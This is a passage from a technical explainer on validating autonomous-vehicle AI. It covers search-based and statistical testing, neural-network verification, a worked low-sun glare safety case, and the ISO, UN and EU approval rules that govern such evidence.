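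Engineers also need to know both the distribution they sampled from and the real one. In an evolutionary search such as NSGA-II, the probability of generating a scenario depends on all earlier generations, so they can't simply reweight the runs. They can use the search to find difficult regions, then define a fixed distribution q that favours these regions and draw new runs from it. The real distribution p is often harder to obtain. Zhao and colleagues point out that it changes over time, for example with new roads and roadworks.

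### Estimates for separate conditions

Another option is to divide the operational design domain into situations and estimate a failure rate for each. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, do this for individual networks, using data from real operation. For a situation with r failures and s successes, the estimated failure rate is

r/(r + s + W) + a × W/(r + s + W),

where a is the rate assumed before seeing any data and W is the weight of that assumption. With a = 0.5 and W = 2, the estimate is 10% after 8 successes and 0.1% after 998. A single rate for all situations would hide this difference in evidence. CUBICS then weights each estimate by how often the situation occurs, as in the low-sun calculation.

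The method assumes the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation. If "rain" includes both drizzle and downpours, the estimate is valid only for the mix of the two in the data. Defining situations more narrowly makes the assumption more plausible but leaves less data for each.

*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also divides scenarios into cells and requires a minimum number of tests in each. About 300 independent, failure-free tests show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in one cell is below 1%. With 100 cells, however, up to five such conclusions could be wrong on average. To be 95% confident about all 100 at once, engineers need about 760 such tests per cell, or 76,000 in total. They then don't need to know how often each cell occurs, because if the failure rate is below 1% in every cell, it is also below 1% for any mixture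 of them, provided the cells cover the whole domain and the tests within each cell reflect real operation.

### Proofs about neural networks

*Formal verification* proves a statement about every input in a given set. For example, a tiny network might receive the car's speed v in m/s and the distance d to a pedestrian in metres, calculate h = max(0, 2v − d), and brake if h is greater than zero. For speeds from 13 to 14 m/s and distances from 20 to 25 metres, 2v − d is at least 2 × 13 − 25 = 1, so the network brakes for every combination in these ranges, including those nobody has simulated.

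A verification program can pass such ranges through a larger network layer by layer, but they tend to become too wide. Suppose one neuron computes v − 10, another computes v − 11, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The result is always 1, but from the two neurons' ranges, 3 to 4 and 2 to 3, the program can conclude only that it lies between 0 and 2. The program can get a tighter answer by splitting the inputs into smaller ranges or by treating each neuron's possible states separately.

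Both take more computation. A neuron of the common type max(0, x) is either active or inactive, so n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. The ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance, a standard test case for verification, each have only five inputs and 300 such neurons, but that allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Verification programs can still prove properties of these networks because they rule out most combinations without checking each one. Alpamayo R1, the driving model in the noise tests, has 10 billion parameters.

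Camera images cause a different problem, because there is no formula for "all images of a pedestrian in low sun". Engineers can prove that a network's output stays the same when every pixel of one photograph changes by at most a small amount. Such a proof covers slight noise, but not a new pedestrian or a shadow across the road. Engineers can also replace the camera with a mathematical model that turns the positions of the car, the pedestrian and the sun into an image, but the proof then applies only to images that this model can produce.

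A proof that the car stops in time also needs equations for its movement. If these equations assume that the car brakes at 6 m/s², the proof doesn't cover a car that brakes at 5.85 m/s². A proof covers every case within its assumptions, which no number of simulated runs can do. But if the camera model omits glare, neither a proof nor a search will account for it.

### What a search does well

A search gives engineers a specific scenario that they can replay, explain and try to repair, and it often does so quickly. Naziri and Stocco's tool Foresee, for example, found collisions about four times as fast as an exhaustive search, but it missed more than half of them.

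Pareto-based searches also do well at the task they were designed for. *TESTNAV* (2026) searches for combinations of image disturbances that cause the largest errors while changing the input as little as possible. In an experiment with many such trade-offs, it scored 0.704 on how quickly it found them, compared with 0.510 for random search. Knowing which mild disturbances cause large errors is useful to engineers, even if it doesn't show how far the failure region extends.

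Zhao and colleagues use a simple model to show when a search improves safety more than random testing. In the model, a system has a single failure region, and engineers repair the fault completely if they find it. A random scenario from real operation hits the region with probability q, and a search run hits it with probability d. After t runs, the expected failure rate is q(1 − q)ᵗ with random testing and q(1 − d)ᵗ with the search, so the search is better whenever d is greater than q. If q is one in 10,000 and d is one in 100, 300 random runs leave 97% of the original risk on average, while 300 search runs leave 5%.

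The search can also do worse than random testing. Suppose engineers divide 10,000 runs equally among 100 kinds of scenario, and the only kind with failures makes up 20% of real traffic. That kind gets 100 runs, whereas random testing would give it about 2,000. If the search never reaches the failure region, d is zero and all of the risk remains. The model also assumes that a repair creates no new failures, which the retraining experiments on TaxiNet and on driving planners contradict.

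## Using the results in a safety case

The manufacturer has to present the work behind a search or a repair in a form that an approval authority can check. The usual form is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from a broad claim, such as that the car poses no unreasonable risk within its operational design domain. Engineers divide this claim into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence. A confirmed triggering condition can become the subject of one narrow claim.

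### A claim about low sun

Suppose engineers have retrained the detector and limited the car to 12 m/s whenever the sun is less than 12 degrees above the horizon. This part of the safety case might then look like the following example, in which the test results are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | With the sun below 10 degrees, the car stops at least 1 metre short of a pedestrian who steps out 25 metres ahead |
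| Argument | Either measure is enough. The retrained detector lets the car brake after 0.5 seconds, as in other light. If braking still starts only after 1 second, the lower speed lets the car stop in time |
| Evidence from simulation | No failures in 300 new scenarios, drawn at random from low-sun driving |
| Evidence from the track | No failures in 12 runs in low sun, and the car's log shows detection on time |
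| Assumptions | The brakes deliver 6 m/s², and the car knows the time and its position |
| Open doubts | Sunlight reflected from a wet road, or low sun combined with a dirty lens |

Writing down the assumptions lets us test the argument. The car must stop within 24 metres to meet the claim. The next table shows its stopping distance if one of the measures fails, first with the assumed brakes and then on a wet road where they slow it at only 5 m/s².

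| Measures that work | Speed and delay | 6 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector only | 14 m/s, 0.5 s | 23.3 m | 26.6 m |
| Speed limit only | 12 m/s, 1 s | 24.0 m | 26.4 m |
| Both | 12 m/s, 0.5 s | 18.0 m | 20.4 m |

On the wet road, the car needs both measures, so the argument that either one is enough is wrong. If the operational design domain includes rain, engineers have to change the argument or the car. For example, a speed limit of 11 m/s on wet roads would again be enough by itself, with a stopping distance of 23.1 metres.

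The two kinds of evidence support different parts of the claim. The 300 simulations show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in low sun is below 1%, but only in the simulator. The 12 track runs use a real car, but alone they rule out only failure rates above 22%, so they are more useful for checking whether the simulator predicts detection times and stopping distances correctly.

Engineers should also run the old software through the same 300 scenarios. If the old version failed in 60% of low-sun encounters, it should fail in about 180 of the scenarios. If it passes them all, the test cannot detect the original problem, and the repaired car's perfect result is not evidence that the repair worked.

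The safety case should record any open doubts and the evidence that would resolve them. For example, recordings of wet streets with a low sun ahead would show whether reflections delay detection. Anyone checking the evidence also needs the exact software and simulator versions, parameter values and random seeds. Hodge and colleagues use a language model to turn safety requirements into scenarios in a structured text format, so that an assessor can trace each simulation result back to a requirement.

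### What the ISO standards ask for

ISO describes ISO 21448 as a general argument framework with guidance on design, verification, validation and activities during operation. The table follows Hodge and colleagues' summary of the standard's clauses and adds what each could mean for the low-sun example.

| Clause | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Identify triggering conditions | The search results and the 10-degree rule |
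| 8 | Consider the residual risk and reduce it as far as reasonably practicable | The reasons for accepting the risk that remains after the repair |
| 9 | Develop a verification strategy | A plan that sets the number of tests and the pass mark in advance |
| 10 | Verify known scenarios | Tests on both sides of the 10-degree boundary |
| 11 | Validate the system in unknown scenarios | Random simulations, new searches and road tests |

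"Reasonably practicable" in clause 8 means that engineers keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost far more than its safety benefit.

A safety case needs different evidence for known and unknown scenarios. For a known hazardous scenario, engineers can show that the car now handles it and find the point at which it starts to fail. They cannot do this for scenarios that nobody has thought of, so they have to argue that few dangerous ones remain or that the remaining ones are rare. The 300 low-sun simulations belong under clause 10, which covers known scenarios. They contribute almost nothing to clause 11, which covers unknown ones, because the engineers chose the condition in advance.

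ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI in road vehicles, complements ISO 21448 with requirements for the whole life of an AI system. According to Hodge and colleagues, developers must generate artificial edge cases to find gaps in the data and the model, to detect behaviour that varies between identical runs, and to test how far the model generalises. In the low-sun example, they would have to investigate why the detector was weak. The cause might be that few training images showed a low sun. The specification doesn't prescribe methods for meeting its objectives, so a manufacturer could use SEDE, a decision tree or something else, but has to justify the choice.

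A second edition of ISO 21448 is at an early stage. ISO lists it as an approved project at stage 20.00, which means the responsible committee has registered it in its work programme. The 2022 edition remains current until the new one replaces it.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. The two sets of rules are meant to have the same technical requirements.

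The rules contain few fixed tests. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum, records in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft did not prescribe a single performance figure. A manufacturer therefore has more freedom to choose its evidence, but has to explain why that evidence is sufficient.

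Simulation is acceptable as evidence only if the manufacturer shows it is credible. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria and that manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials. For the low-sun claim, the manufacturer would have to report that the car passed 300 simulations and also show that simulated glare affects the detector much as real glare does.

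Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a draft that requires the safety case to contain claims, arguments and supporting evidence. After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer must monitor it and report critical and significant occurrences, and the car must record safety-relevant data. Engineers can use these data to test their assumptions about exposure. If the data include the time, the position and every encounter with a pedestrian, engineers can calculate how often the sun was actually low during these encounters and whether the car braked late more often when it was.

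Because serious crashes are rare, such monitoring also needs earlier warning signs. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a European Commission study of possible indicators, based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, which means it would rate a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. This indicator is useful for monitoring a fleet, but it provides little information about pedestrians, so the low-sun claim needs its own indicator, such as the time from a pedestrian's appearance to the start of braking.

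### When the UN rules take effect

Under the official notification by the United Nations (2026), Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object. The notification is dated 30 July 2026 and gives them six months to do so. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gives January 2027 for the rules, while UN News expected them to enter into force about a month after the vote.

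Global Technical Regulation No. 26, by contrast, does not bind manufacturers until countries put it into their own law. The forum entered it in a global registry on the day of the vote, with twelve parties in favour and three abstentions, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026). In *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the US road safety regulator NHTSA says that each party is expected to start a national process to adopt all or part of the regulation, and must explain in writing why if it decides that it cannot. NHTSA is also updating its own voluntary guidance, possibly with chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

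A guidance document will explain how to apply both sets of rules, including how to judge simulators and structure a safety case, without adding obligations. It went to the forum's session of 16 to 20 November 2026 for consideration only, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) schedules possible adoption for March 2027. Manufacturers preparing a safety case now can use the draft, but its wording may change.

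The rules will also change. GlobalAutoRegs lists at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts due by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029. The topics include the credibility of tests and *end-to-end* driving, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to deciding how to drive. Japan has raised concerns that it is hard to see how such a model reaches a decision, reproduce the decision, or find the root cause of an accident. The last concern directly affects the methods for explaining failures. Engineers can normally check whether the detector is at fault by giving the planning software the pedestrian's true position, but an end-to-end model may have no separate detector whose output they could replace.

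### The EU's type-approval rules

The European Union has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. A manufacturer needs *type approval*, an authority's confirmation that a type of vehicle meets the requirements. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios, because the European Commission considers tests alone insufficient for such complex systems. The regulation also includes criteria for assessing manufacturers' validation results, particularly those from virtual toolchains. The application must describe how the manufacturer selected its scenarios and which methods and tools it used.

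The regulation's definition of critical scenarios includes "low sunlight glaring cameras", the condition in the example, so a manufacturer could hardly argue that glare was unforeseeable. The regulation's definition of operational safety also covers missed detections, false detections and disturbances such as shadows, when these occur without any fault in the system.

"Unreasonable risk" means that the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A list of repaired conditions cannot show that a car avoids unreasonable risk, even if every repair works. The manufacturer also needs the car's overall failure rate and a comparable figure for human drivers. A low sun dazzles human drivers too, so a fair comparison has to include their failures in that light.

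*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment that took effect in March 2026, covers automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. It is a step towards approving such cars in unlimited numbers. Previously, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type per year in the EU.

The amendment leaves the criteria for virtual testing unchanged but adds test scenarios for parking. In one, testers put objects in the car's path that are hard for its sensors to detect, such as ones that barely stand out from the background. In another, they cover a sensor. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can ask for additional scenarios. A manufacturer could use a simulator search to find the most difficult objects before the authority does.

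The rules for less automated cars also cover virtual testing. United Nations Regulation No. 171, which applies to systems that assist a driver with steering and speed, has an annex of principles for assessing the credibility of virtual toolchains.

### Which research methods companies use

Regulators let manufacturers choose the search method, but little public information exists on which methods they choose. For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at one large car company. Two of the four researchers work at Volvo Cars. Four practitioners proposed 12 open questions about testing, and five rated them. The two highest-rated questions, at 4.4 out of 5, were how the architecture of an end-to-end system affects testing and how to argue that the tests of such a system are complete. The credibility of simulation came next with 4.2.

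The researchers screened 1,389 search results for papers on the top two questions and selected 17. Sixteen present ways to generate critical scenarios, and only one deals with completeness. Research has thus concentrated on finding more failures, but the practitioners also need to know when they have tested enough.

The practitioners said they already used techniques like those in one of the papers, which combines Markov chain Monte Carlo with *subset simulation*. Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare failure in steps. Suppose the car comes within 5 metres of a pedestrian in 10% of random encounters, within 2 metres in 10% of those, within 1 metre in 10% of those, and hits the pedestrian in 10% of the last group. The probability of a collision is then 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. At each step, the Markov chain starts from the runs that got close enough and generates more like them.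 Four steps of 1,000 runs can give a usable estimate, whereas 4,000 ordinary random runs would contain no collision about two times out of three. The practitioners said the main difficulty is the large number of parameters in a realistic scenario.

The table shows how they judged some of the other methods.

| Method | Reaction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the hardest scenarios that a car can still handle | Highly valuable | Differences between systems show most clearly near the limit |
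| Hold less important parameters fixed during a search | Highly useful | Helps with a growing scenario database |
| Put a misleading pattern on a pedestrian's shirt | Highly relevant | They had seen clothing colours hide pedestrians from the system |
| Generate scenarios from a grammar and evolve them | Promising, but not yet practical | Many of their scenarios are recordings that they cannot freely change |
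| Use reinforcement learning to violate several requirements | Doubtful | Scenarios were hard to interpret and possibly unrealistic |
| Change individual pixels to mislead steering | Doubtful | A real camera may never produce such images |
| Search for deadlocks between several automated cars | Low priority | Collisions matter more |

The practitioners were interested in two methods that generate realistic images or video, but both seemed too complex to them because each combines several models that engineers would have to fit into the company's existing tools. The practitioners also wanted a common framework for comparing methods.

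These opinions come from workshops at a single company and are mostly based on short summaries of the papers, so they don't show how widely the industry uses any method. The review also covers only papers about end-to-end driving, so it doesn't indicate whether suppliers of in-car cameras use methods such as SEDE. But the practitioners' objections would apply to those suppliers too, since a company without a suitable simulator or access to the network's internals cannot adopt SEDE quickly.

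### Questions for an assessor

An assessor who receives the results of a search has to judge both what the manufacturer tested and what it didn't. The simulator is one of the hardest parts to judge. Of the 235 studies of the reality gap that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 61 reported measurements from more than one of four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. A manufacturer that follows common research practice may therefore have shown that its simulated images look right without checking whether the car brakes at the right moment.

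| Question | Answer that should worry the assessor |
|---|---|
| Where did the parameter ranges come from? | "They are the simulator's default settings." |
| Which conditions in the operational design domain can the simulator not produce? | "None", or "We haven't compared the two." |
| Who decided which failures were invalid, and why? | "A filter removed them, and nobody looked at them." |
| How did random sampling do with the same number of runs? | "We didn't try it." |
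| How many different kinds of failure did you find? | "We found 4,000 failures." |
| What evidence links the condition to the failure? | "The rule predicts failures with 95% accuracy." |
| Which simulated passes did you repeat with a real car? | "We repeated only the failures." |
| How often does the condition occur on the road? | "It occurred in 30% of our search runs." |
| Which scenarios got worse after the repair? | "We don't know, but the overall pass rate went up." |
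| Did you test the software that you intend to sell? | "It has had only minor updates since." |
| What result in service would make you withdraw the claim? | "We'd look at that if it happened." |

A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. If the simulator can't produce glare, a million more runs won't support the claim about low sun. The assessor can check some answers directly by picking a few passed and failed runs from the log and asking the engineers to repeat them. If they can't reproduce the runs because nobody saved the settings or the software version, the assessor can't verify the other results either.
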